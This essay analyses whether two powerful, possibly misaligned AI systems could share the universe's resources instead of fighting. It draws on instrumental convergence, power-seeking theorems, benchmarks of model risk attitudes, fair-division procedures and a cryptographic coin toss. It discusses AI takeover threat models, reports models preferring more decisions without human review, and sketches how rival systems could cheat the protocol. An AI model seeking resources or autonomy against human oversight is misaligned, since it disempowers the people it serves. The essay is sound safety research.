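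Insatiability in this sense doesn't stop A and B from dividing resources. If A becomes a thousand times better at turning resources into whatever it wants, half the unit is worth a thousand times more to it, but so is a 50% chance of getting 0.8 of the unit. The smallest share it will accept therefore stays at 0.4. For the same reason, capability cancels out of Mohseni's condition for when trade can benefit both humans and an AI that doesn't care about them. Only a change in the shape of A's utility function would change the share A needs.

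### Would advanced AI want everything?

Mohseni draws partly on the argument, which Goldstein repeats, that more resources help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, in two papers that Bostrom calls pioneering. He wrote that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

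Bostrom applies this even to a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using more resources to check that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if acquiring resources has no downside, the system has no reason to stop. So a system can try to acquire everything and still have steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a tenth of the unit would make it 99.9 per cent sure of success. It would take the tenth rather than fight, because the other nine tenths could add at most 0.1 percentage points, while a war would bring an even chance of defeat and perhaps of no paperclips at all.

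Bostrom's main case is a superintelligence that faces no serious rivals, but A and B are agents that may face others of similar power. He says that strategic considerations complicate the argument for such agents in ways nobody fully understands, and that an agent in competition may not find expansion worthwhile.

*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a more forceful case that a superintelligence would prefer to share the universe with as few others as possible, ideally none, because an undivided universe offers more resources for any preference that can't be satisfied once and for all. It would therefore want to stop humans from building a competitor. But a system that wants the whole universe may still accept half, and the supplement doesn't argue that it would choose war over an even split. Its closing note describes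 a hypothetical coalition of superintelligences that has already agreed to divide the reachable resources and wants to keep newcomers out.

The supplement also supposes that an AI might care about ten thousand or ten million strange things at once. If some of these preferences can be fully satisfied, the AI would probably spend its first resources where they helped most, so there is reason to expect diminishing returns, at least until only the open-ended preferences remain.

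In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the argument shows advanced AI would seek resources no matter what it had to sacrifice. He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe must establish the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

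He examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or shut down for good. If any assignment of rewards to these states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the right-hand room as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to keep their options open, and conjecture that they will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

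Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also describes a variant in which the shutdown state becomes "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it. Either designers could make dangerous agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents want. His last objection is that real agents get their values from training and learning, not from random rearrangement. He helps old ladies across the road, and this isn't luck, even though most rearrangements of his values would have him rob them.

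This last objection is convincing against using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad's positive evidence about AI is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's account of what it would do is only modest evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. A and B could also come into conflict over much less than the disempowerment of humanity.

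An earlier paper, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, bears more directly on whether they could share. It reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's finding that, if we assume little about how designers build an agent, we can expect it to pursue only a few things, such as keeping its options open, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. The last of these counts against war, which would leave A's whole future to chance. The paper also describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that supports the fear that AI would seek more and more resources. An agent in the model values each region of the universe separately and adds the values up, so it will drain a region it doesn't care about to benefit one it does. If such an agent valued all regions equally, half of them, with half of the resources, would be worth half as much as the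 whole. Its goal would then be proportional, and two agents with that goal could divide the universe between them.

### How current models treat gambles

Researchers have begun to measure the certainty equivalents of actual AI models. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked language models to choose between an even chance of 20 imaginary tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. This gamble matches the war between A and B, with 20 tokens in place of the winner's 0.8, so half the unit corresponds to 12.5 tokens. A model with a square-root goal would accept 5 tokens, and one that squared its winnings would need at least about 14. Two evenly matched systems would have no acceptable split only if the smallest sure amounts they would accept averaged more than 12.5 tokens.

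None of the reported results comes near that. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral on this scale. In a related test of nine models from several companies, with gambles that averaged ten tokens, the highest figure was 10.44, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick when it chose for itself. These figures are well below the limit when d is 0.2, so a split remains possible. When d is 0.001, however, the limit falls to 10.01 tokens, and a test that moves in whole-token steps can't reliably show whether a model is above or below it.

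Larger stakes made several models more cautious. When the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10 per cent to 24 per cent. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash it rose from about 5 to 15 per cent, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick and the small model Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The models also tended to be more cautious when told that their tokens would decide something else, such as how many extra processor cores an AI received. Two rival systems that behaved this way would find it easier to settle as the stake grew.

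A scenario about autonomy produced a sharper contrast. The models chose between making a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it over a sure 34, as a system would if it valued autonomy in proportion to the amount it had. Opus 5 accepted a sure 14 instead of the gamble, explaining that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. Its caution doesn't necessarily mean that autonomy had diminishing returns for it, because it may not have wanted more autonomy at all.

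Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models have become better at calculating averages and more inclined to choose by them. They add that choices in such lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Their figures also show that Opus 5 gave less stable answers than the three other leading models they compared it with, although their text calls it more stable. A system that fights for resources might have quite different preferences from a model that answers questions about imaginary tokens.

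Older results for small models are less orderly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices of six open models and tested how well each function predicted further choices between two options. The best function predicted 94 per cent of one Llama model's choices, but only 60 per cent for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about half right. The best-fitting curves often lacked the steadily diminishing returns that economists usually assume. If A were like the DeepSeek model, B couldn't work out A's smallest acceptable share from any of the shapes in the table. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models also differ in how cautious they are overall and in how strongly they respond to risk, so A's and B's goals might not have the same shape.

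Developers may be able to choose the shape of an AI system's utility function. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models towards the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is an amount in dollars. This function always favours more money, so it fits an expansive goal, but the benefit of each additional dollar shrinks quickly. An even chance of $100 is worth about $38, and an even chance of any sum is worth at most about $69. As the stake grows, the smallest sure amount the system would accept instead of the gamble therefore becomes a smaller and smaller share of it. Following a 2026 proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, the researchers aim to make misaligned AI systems cheap to pay for cooperating with humans.

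After training, two of Google's Gemma models came close to the behaviour the researchers got by describing a cautious character in the prompt. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models learned less on the standard test but did well when the question format changed. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of caution. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

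Caution of this kind would make peace between A and B easier to reach, but it could leave A with a much smaller share. Suppose A's utility levelled off so quickly that it would accept as little as 0.07 of the unit to avoid a war, while B's goal stayed proportional. If only B could make an offer, it would offer A 0.07 and keep the rest, even though the two are equally strong. A's developers might hesitate to train it this way unless B's developers did the same.

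## Compensating the side that goes without

Suppose A and B both have proportional goals, so each would accept a reasonable share, but part of the unit is a machine that stops working if cut in two. The oldest solution is to give the machine to one side and have that side compensate the other. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a short teaching page, concludes that indivisible issues explain war "in theory but not in practice", because states can make such side payments. Side payments work for A and B only if the system that gets the machine has enough to compensate the other.

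### How much the payer needs

Let s be the machine's fraction of the total value, and suppose A and B can divide the rest as finely as they like. If A takes the machine, it can offer B at most the remaining 1 − s. B expects 0.4 from a war, so compensation can work only if s is at most 0.6.

If s is 0.55, A can take the machine and offer B anything from 0.40 to 0.45. B does slightly better than it would in a war, and A does much better. If s is 0.7, B gets at most 0.3 even if A gives up everything except the machine, so B fights. A would be willing to give B the extra 0.1 it needs, since A would hold 0.7 and expects only 0.4 from war, but A has nothing left to give except the machine.

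Compensation is hardest to arrange between equally strong rivals. If A's chance of winning were 0.7, B would expect only 0.24 from war and would let A keep a machine worth up to 0.76. Compensation is also easier when war would be more destructive. If d were 0.4 and the rivals were equally strong, each would expect 0.3 from war, so B would barely be willing to accept the 0.3 left over when s is 0.7.

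Payments can also lose value on the way. Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, models transfers between groups inside a country as a "leaky bucket" and expects costless ones to be the exception. With s at 0.55, B would rather fight if more than about 11 per cent of its 0.45 disappeared in the transfer. (A payment can also cause offence, as the Israeli and Palestinian surveys found.)

### Paying out of the stake

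With s at 0.7, A could buy the machine if it owned something outside the dispute that was worth 0.1 to B and less than 0.3 to A. But if A and B both claim everything within reach, any payment must come out of the stake.

Ordinary trade doesn't have this difficulty because, as the bargaining essay *Gains from trade* points out, traders who fail to agree keep the goods they brought. Experimental markets for AI agents often work the same way. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two agents that run out of messages before reaching a deal keep their initial inventories. If A and B fail to agree, however, each has only its chances in a war to fall back on.

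An auction has the same problem. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* favours a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so that nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. This assumes that everyone has enough money to bid their full valuation. If the machine makes up 0.7 of everything A and B could own, neither can bid that much, because everything else they could own comes to only 0.3.

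However, A may be able to compensate B with what the machine produces. A power station can't be split in half and still work, but its electricity is easy to share. If s is 0.7 and the machine's whole value lies in its output, one seventh of that output is worth 0.1, which is exactly what B lacks. A could give up as much as three sevenths and still do as well as it would in a war. The machine is therefore effectively divisible, provided B can count on A to keep delivering.

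Taking turns works the same way, with B using the machine for between one seventh and three sevenths of the time. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two people who would achieve more by working together on Sunday afternoons, but would each slightly rather work alone than join the other's project. If the choice comes up every week, they can alternate. If it comes up only once, one can pay the other, or they can toss a coin. Taking turns is little use when the first turn decides everything. If the machine launches the probe that colonises the galaxy, B gains nothing from having it the following year.

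A and B could also link several disputes. If they quarrelled over two equally valuable machines, each could take one, although neither would yield if they argued about one machine at a time. Ord's example is a senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most. But when two systems claim everything, all their disputes are already part of the same negotiation, so they have no others to link. They can still look for separate parts within the stake and check whether both want the same ones.

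### When A and B value things differently

Suppose A values the machine at 0.7 and the rest at 0.3, while B values the machine at 0.4 and the rest at 0.6. If A takes the machine and B takes everything else, the split is worth 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B, while war is worth only 0.4 to each.

A values the machine as much as in the case where compensation failed, but B now values the rest more. The exchange works as long as the rest is worth at least 0.4 to B and the machine is worth at least 0.4 to A. If war destroyed almost nothing (d = 0.001), each system would expect about 0.5 from fighting, and the exchange would still give both of them more. So a difference in values can make peace worthwhile even when war would do hardly any damage.

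Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, uses differences of this kind to argue for compromise. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of controlling the future and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. In the compromise, the welfarists remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keep some of everything for diversity. Tomasik supposes that each side might then get 60.

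Tomasik applies the same idea to a race between one faction that wants paperclips and another that wants happy minds. The paperclip faction needs planets with iron and carbon, and the other needs stars to power its simulations, so both gain by trading planets for stars. Neither owns any planets or stars yet, but Tomasik argues that a faction with a proportional goal and an even chance of winning can reason as if it already owned half of everything, and can compensate the other by giving up part of what it might have won.

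This is a good reply to the worry that an agent that claims everything has nothing to trade, but it doesn't make the stake any larger. If A and B both put 0.7 of the value on the machine, one of them still gets the machine and the other gets at most 0.3, even if each is treated as the owner of half.

Ord argues that even people with opposite views on an issue can trade, so long as they agree about something else. In his example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to give the money to Oxfam. The trade can still work if both are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, they should still agree if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as one for their own campaign. A and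 B may have no other cause they both value, since each has only one goal. But each can spend on its own goal what it would have spent on weapons.

How much A and B could gain from a trade depends on how differently they value the parts of the stake. They may want similar things, since almost any goal arguably calls for more energy and matter. Two systems that both store files would place the same value on each disk and gain nothing by swapping disks. A paperclip maker and a system that calculates digits of pi would both want energy and metal, but probably in different proportions, and that difference is enough for both to gain from a trade.

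Diminishing returns are another source of gains. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents in distant parts of the universe that can benefit each other without communicating. Two types of agent start with equal resources and can invest them in either type's goal. The gains from compromise are larger when returns follow a logarithm than when they follow a square root, because the logarithm flattens faster. Systems with proportional goals would gain nothing from diminishing returns, so their gains from compromise depend on wanting different things.

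### The adjusted winner procedure

When there is only a machine and a remainder to divide, the exchange is obvious. For longer lists, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed a procedure called adjusted winner, described in their books of 1996 and 1999. NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website based on those two books, explains it with a divorcing couple, Bob and Carol, who each distribute 100 points among the items they have to divide.

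| Item | Bob's points | Carol's points | First goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement account | 40 | 50 | Carol |
| Home | 30 | 20 | Bob |
| Summer cottage | 10 | 15 | Carol |
| Investments | 10 | 10 | Bob |
| Other | 10 | 5 | Bob |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Carol then has 65 points and Bob has 40. They gave the investments equal points, so those go to Bob, which brings him to 50.

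Carol must then give something back until their totals are equal. For each item she holds, divide her points by Bob's. The retirement account comes to 1.25 and the cottage to 1.5, which means that Carol loses 1.25 points for every point Bob gains from the account, and 1.5 for every point he gains from the cottage. She starts with the account because it is the cheaper way to help him. Giving him all of it would put him far ahead, at 90 points to 15, so they split it. If Bob gets a fraction f of the account, the totals are equal when

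50 + 40f = 15 + 50(1 − f).

This makes f one sixth, and each of them ends up with about 56.7 points.

At most one item needs dividing, because the leader hands over whole items until the next one would put the other side ahead, then hands over just enough of that item to make the totals equal. Macmillan's *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* gives Brams and Taylor's theorem that the result is equitable (both get the same number of points), envy-free (neither would rather have the other's share) and Pareto-optimal (no other allocation would help one without hurting the other). The order in which the leader gives up items guarantees Pareto-optimality.

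The procedure also works for disputed issues. NYU applies it to the negotiations between the United States and Panama over the Panama Canal, using point values that the decision analyst Howard Raiffa published in 1982. There were ten issues, including defence rights, compensation and how long the treaty would last. Each country gets its way on several issues, and they compromise on one, land and water, where Panama gets about 87 per cent of what it wanted, so that both finish with 66 points. The calculation was made afterwards, so it doesn't show that the governments would have accepted the procedure.

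Nobody knows in advance which item the parties will have to split, and it may be indivisible. With the valuations above, A first wins the machine for 70 points and B wins the rest for 60, so A must give B one eleventh of the machine to equalize their points. NYU suggests that in such cases a mediator could announce the proportions without revealing who gets the larger part. The parties would then agree on how much compensation the one that takes the whole item owes the other, and both would have a reason to be fair because neither knows which side it will be on. Alternatively, B could use the machine one day in eleven, or A and B could stay at 70 and 60, since they don't need equal points to avoid war.

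Equal points don't guarantee peace either. An honest party always gets at least 50 of its own points, which is more than the 40 that A and B each expect from an even war. But the procedure doesn't adjust for strength, and a system with more than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning would expect more than 50 points from fighting. Tomasik accepts that a compromise has to give more to the stronger side.

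A party can also gain by lying about what it values. In NYU's example, Carol values a Matisse at 75 points and a Picasso at 25, and Bob's values are the reverse. Honest reports give each of them 75. If Carol knows Bob's values and he doesn't know hers, she can claim to value the Matisse at only 26. She still wins it, but because she seems to be far behind, she also receives a third of the Picasso. Her true total rises to about 83, while Bob's falls to about 50.

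If Bob tries the same trick at the same time, he reports 74 for the Matisse and 26 for the Picasso. Each then wins the painting they like less, the reported totals are already equal, and both end up with 25. For A and B, that would be worse than war. Two systems able to check each other's objectives could catch such lies before dividing anything.

### How language models divide indivisible goods

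Researchers have tested whether current AI models find and accept such exchanges. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items, such as a diamond and a rum barrel. Each pirate valued each item at a random amount from $1 to $50. Each model answered 1,500 questions that 150 people had already answered. In one version, the model saw how much it and the others valued the bundles and could swap its bundle with another pirate's.

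Every model took more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. A model in A's position would therefore probably see the benefit of exchanging the rest for the machine. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, although a substantial fraction of people did.

The models also accepted shares less often than people did. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, people judged a share acceptable 73 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 30 per cent. The more advanced models almost never accepted shares that met only a relaxed standard of fairness, such as one that lets a pirate envy another as long as removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Often no division of indivisible goods meets a stricter standard, and Han and colleagues warn that a strict model could block a deal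 that would leave everyone better off. But the models lost nothing by refusing in this experiment, and a system that had to choose between an unequal share and a war might accept shares that these models rejected.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods fairly among other people and put each problem to each model 100 times. In one problem, which tested compensation, three people were to share three goods and 5 units of money. The best answer gives the first and third person each a good worth 45 to them, and gives the second a good worth 40 to them plus all the money, so everyone has 45. People found this solution 55.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 8 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never found it.

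When GPT-4o could instead choose from a short list of solutions, it picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time, so its main difficulty was finding that solution. The models' explanations also contained faulty comparisons and other logical errors. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), models bargained over one or two issues. Sometimes their priorities differed, so both could gain by conceding what mattered less to them. GPT-4 reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 28 per cent of games, even though failure to agree on any issue left both with nothing. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 tasks between buyers and sellers, reports that models now reach agreement easily but seldom find the best deal. Claude's agreements came close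 to the greatest possible joint gain in 21.2 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.4's in 14.5 per cent. Only about 8 per cent of either model's agreements were also fair. A and B could keep the peace even if they bargained much worse than these models, because each needs only a deal that gives it more than 0.4.

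## Settling the dispute by lottery

If A and B each place 0.7 of the total value at stake on a machine they can't divide, the one that goes without it gets at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from a war. Taking turns doesn't help either if the machine's first use decides everything. But they could toss a coin for it, which would give each the same chance of winning as an even war and spare the machine any damage from fighting.

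### War is already a lottery

Powell turned this idea into a general argument. A war over an indivisible unit gives it to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and destroys a fraction d of its value. A and B could instead agree to a lottery that awards the unit with the same probabilities and destroys nothing. A would expect p rather than p(1 − d), and B would expect 1 − p rather than (1 − p)(1 − d). Their gains, pd for A and (1 − p)d for B, add up to d, the amount the war would have destroyed.

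In the running example, the draw is worth 0.5 to each system and war is worth 0.4. If A had only a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, a draw with matching odds would be worth 0.30 to A and 0.70 to B, while war would be worth 0.24 and 0.56. The odds don't have to match exactly. When A and B are equally strong, any draw that gives A between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance leaves both better off than war would. The same limits would apply to A's share if they could divide the stake.

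The argument also covers more complicated contests. Powell considers any way of settling the dispute in which A wins with probability p_A, B wins with probability p_B, and a victory destroys a fraction of the stake, d_A if A wins and d_B if B wins. Such a contest is worth p_A(1 − d_A) to A and p_B(1 − d_B) to B, while a lottery with the same odds is worth p_A and p_B. For instance, suppose each side is equally likely to win a war, but A's victory would destroy a tenth of the stake and B's would destroy half. The war is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, while a fair lottery is worth 0.5 to each.

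Powell compares the draw to arbitration. Two firms disputing a contract will prefer binding arbitration to a lawsuit if their chances are about the same in both, because arbitration costs less. This works only if the loser can't go to court anyway, and Powell thinks the real difficulty for states is likewise that they may be unable to commit to the result.

The idea was not entirely Powell's. Fearon had remarked in 1995 that rivals could create an intermediate settlement by choosing between two outcomes at random or alternating between them, and Powell also credits *War and the State*, a 2004 manuscript by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. But Fearon still thought an indivisible stake could in principle explain a war. Powell denies this, even for a stake that can't be physically divided. He directs the argument at Hassner, Goddard and Toft. He accepts that states may bargain harder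 over some kinds of territory than others, and finds the question interesting, but he doesn't think the answer would explain why they fight.

The lottery also helps parties that like risk. Fearon had warned that such parties might prefer war to every available division, as A and B do when both value a share at its square. But a party that likes to gamble should prefer the same gamble without the destruction, and Powell credits Fearon with pointing out that the argument extends to this case. Their positions don't really contradict each other, because Fearon's warning concerns only sure divisions, while Powell considers any agreement, including a lottery.

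Powell makes the same claim for disputes in which attacking first gives an advantage, but there it is less reassuring. Suppose a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.7, and A and B are equally likely to attack first. War is still worth 0.4 to each on average, so both would rather hold the draw. But A would expect 0.56, more than the draw offers, from attacking while B waited for the draw, and the same is true for B. An agreement that both prefer to war therefore exists, but each has a reason to break it before the draw.

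### When a draw is better than a split

If A and B can divide the unit, the shape of their goals determines whether they should split it or draw for it. The table compares the options for two equally strong systems with the same kind of goal. In the column for the machine, the winner of a fair draw takes the machine, worth 0.7 of the unit, and the loser takes the remaining 0.3.

| Utility of a share x | Even split | Fair draw for everything | Fair draw for the machine | War |
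|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (proportional) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| √x (diminishing returns) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| x² (increasing returns) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Two systems with increasing returns would rather fight than divide the unit evenly, but they value a lottery for the whole unit much more than either. They also have more room to negotiate the odds than systems with proportional goals, because war damage reduces their utility more. A winner whose utility is the square of its share loses 36 per cent of that utility when fighting destroys 20 per cent of the unit. Each system will accept any lottery that gives it more than a 32 per cent chance, so A's chance can be anywhere between 32 and 68 per cent.

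Such systems must draw lots for the whole unit. If they draw only for the machine and the loser gets the rest, each system expects only 0.29, which is worse than war, so they would fight.

With diminishing returns, an even split is best. If the machine makes that impossible, the systems should draw lots for the machine and give the loser everything else. Drawing lots for the whole unit is still better than war, but it would waste much of what they could gain from peace. With proportional goals, these three options are equally good on average. A and B would still have a practical reason to choose an even split where they can, because a system left with nothing would have a motive to go back on the deal.

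A system with increasing returns may also face one with diminishing returns. If A's utility is the square of its share and B's is the square root, A values a fair lottery for the whole as highly as a certain share of 0.71, and B values it as highly as a certain share of 0.25. Both therefore prefer a division that gives A 0.73 and B 0.27 to the lottery, because B will accept a smaller share to avoid the risk.

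A draw becomes more useful compared with a split when war would destroy very little. If d is 0.001, even slightly increasing returns rule out every split between equal rivals, while a fair draw still beats war, but only narrowly. If each side values a share at its square, war is worth 0.499 and the draw 0.5, so a small disagreement about the odds could make one side refuse the draw. Some threshold goals gain nothing from a draw.

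### Holding the draw

A and B first have to agree on the odds and define the prize. In Powell's model, the winner of a war takes all the territory and eliminates the loser. A lottery leaves the loser in existence, and if the winner must then use part of the unit to guard against it, the prize is worth less than the whole. If guarding takes 0.15 of the unit, the value of the lottery falls from 0.5 to 0.425, which is still better than war. If it takes more than 0.2, both systems would rather fight. They could solve this by making the loser's disarmament part of the prize, provided the loser carries it out.

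Next they need a source of randomness that neither can influence or predict. An agreed digit from a future measurement of a distant star's radio noise might work, if each has its own telescope. But A might suspect that B can predict the noise better than B admits.

The computer scientist Manuel Blum published a way around this in the early 1980s. He imagined a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to toss a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. If one of them tosses and reports the result, the other has no reason to believe it. If each calls out a choice, whoever speaks second can pick the winning answer. Blum's solution is for one of them to commit to a choice, without revealing it, before hearing the other's.

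Blum's own version relied on number theory, but the idea is easier to follow with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but working back from it to the text should be practically impossible. A and B could use a hash function as follows.

1. A secretly picks a number from 0 to 99, attaches a long random string to it, and sends B the fingerprint of the two together.
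2. B picks its own number from 0 to 99 and sends it openly.
3. A reveals its number and the string, and B checks that they produce the fingerprint it received.
4. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. A wins if the result is below 50.

If A picked 71 and B picked 58, the sum is 129, the last two digits are 29, and A wins. To give A a 30 per cent chance, they would set the limit at 30 instead. The result is fair as long as at least one of them picked at random and kept the choice hidden until the other's was fixed, because adding a random number to any other number makes the last two digits random. If A does this, it doesn't need to trust B's number. Without the string, B could compute the fingerprints of all hundred numbers, see which one matched A's, and choose its own number to win.

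Either system could cheat in this protocol. If A can find two texts that start with different numbers but have the same fingerprint, it can wait for B's number and then reveal whichever text wins. If B can work out A's number from the fingerprint, it can choose its own number to win. Human users accept these risks because nobody is known to be able to do either with a good hash function. A and B might be less willing to, since each would have to judge whether a superhuman rival had secretly found a flaw. B could also cheat by breaking into the machine that generates A's numbers.

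The protocol also has a simpler weakness. A learns the result before B does, and can stop replying if it has lost. If silence counted as losing, B could win by jamming A's messages and claiming that none arrived. A public record that both can write to and neither can erase would solve most of this problem, but cryptography can't force the loser to hand over the unit.

### Programs that toss a coin

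Researchers proposed coin tosses between AI agents well before current language models. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein designed negotiation rules for programs whose owners want different things. Their agents move blocks stacked in numbered slots on a table in a toy world, where picking up or putting down a block takes one unit of effort. A partly achieved goal is worth nothing to an agent.

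In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, one agent wants the white block on top of the black block, and the other wants the black block on top of the white one. No arrangement satisfies both. The agents negotiate how to weight a coin, and the winner of the toss arranges the blocks as it likes. If they can't agree on the weighting, the blocks stay where they are.

The rules select the deal with the highest product of the two agents' gains, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed for fair bargains in 1950. Let w be what each agent's goal is worth to it, c the cost of achieving it alone, and q the first agent's chance of winning the toss. The product is

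q(1 − q)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂).

Whatever the worths and costs are, this is highest when q is one half. Two agents in outright conflict therefore toss a fair coin, even if one would gain ten times as much from winning. Zlotkin and Rosenschein concede that this is wasteful, since the total gain would be higher if the agent with more to gain always won. The agents could fix this if the winner paid the loser, but such payments aren't possible in the model.

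A and B would often need a weighted lottery, because they fight if they fail to agree. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, it expects 0.56 from fighting and only 0.5 from a fair draw. Nash's rule can allow for this by measuring each side's gain relative to what it expects from war. A's chance of winning the lottery, q, is then chosen to maximise (q − 0.56)(1 − q − 0.24), which gives 0.66. This is slightly less than the 0.70 in Powell's matching lottery, because Nash's rule divides the value saved by avoiding war equally, while the matching lottery gives the stronger side more of it.

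Zlotkin and Rosenschein also show that agents in conflict can gain by working together before they toss a coin. Suppose one agent wants a block moved to the left and the other wants it moved to the right, but both want a separate stack of two blocks reversed. Each agent's full goal is worth 12 to it and would cost 10 to achieve alone. If they toss a coin immediately, the winner gains 2 and the loser gains nothing, so each expects 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner can then move the block at a further cost of 2. The winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2, so each expects 3. The paper gives 4, but that figure leaves out the loser's cost, and the paper's own formula for such deals gives 3.

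If each goal were worth only 8, neither agent would gain by pursuing it alone, but if they shared the first part of the work and then tossed a coin, each would gain 1 on average. By the same logic, A and B might together build a machine that neither would find worth building alone, and then draw lots for control of it.

The loser can even help the winner after the toss. In another example, two agents each want one of two stacks reversed and the other left alone, but they disagree about which. Reversing a stack takes 8 units of effort for one agent working alone, but only 2 each for two agents working together. If each agent's goal is worth 10 of these units, each expects a net gain of 1 from the toss if the winner has to work alone and 3 if the loser helps. An agent with no rival would gain only 2, so each is better off for the other's presence even though no outcome can satisfy both. However,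 the loser must be very reliable, because it has to work for a goal it wanted to prevent.

Two agents sometimes do better by tossing a coin even when they could both achieve their goals. In a larger puzzle, a plan that achieves both goals leaves each agent with an average gain of 2, because 20 of its 48 operations only keep the goals from interfering. If the agents do only the shared part of the work and then toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete, the average gain rises to 4. This happens only when a goal is worth little more than the work needed to achieve it.

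Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if each goal is worth at least what it would cost to achieve alone, the agents can always find an acceptable deal of this kind, because a coin toss in the starting position already qualifies. But they assume that agents keep their public commitments, and that someone can monitor this and enforce it if necessary. This removes the obstacle Powell blames for war, which is the inability to make binding commitments. They also assume that agents can do the same things at the same cost, and that each negotiation stands alone, so no agent keeps a promise in order to be trusted next time.

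Their agents can also gain by lying. In a version of the example with the shared stack, one agent pretends that its goal is easier to achieve than it really is. It then seems to gain less from winning, so the agents equalize their apparent gains by agreeing on a weighted coin that gives it a four in seven chance of winning. Its true average gain rises from 2 to about 2.6, and the honest agent's falls to about 1.4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find rules that made honesty the best policy when agents' goals are private.

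### When each side expects to win

A lottery needs odds that both sides accept. Fearon quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Powell's argument assumes that the two states agree on it. He explicitly sets aside problems of information, and his p_A and p_B have definite values only because both states use the same probabilities.

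Two systems can disagree somewhat about who would win a war and still both accept a fair coin toss. If their goals are proportional, each can put its own chance of winning at 62 per cent, as with a split. Systems that value a share at its square can disagree more. Even if each puts its chance at 78 per cent, it will accept the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to it, because it expects slightly less than that from war.

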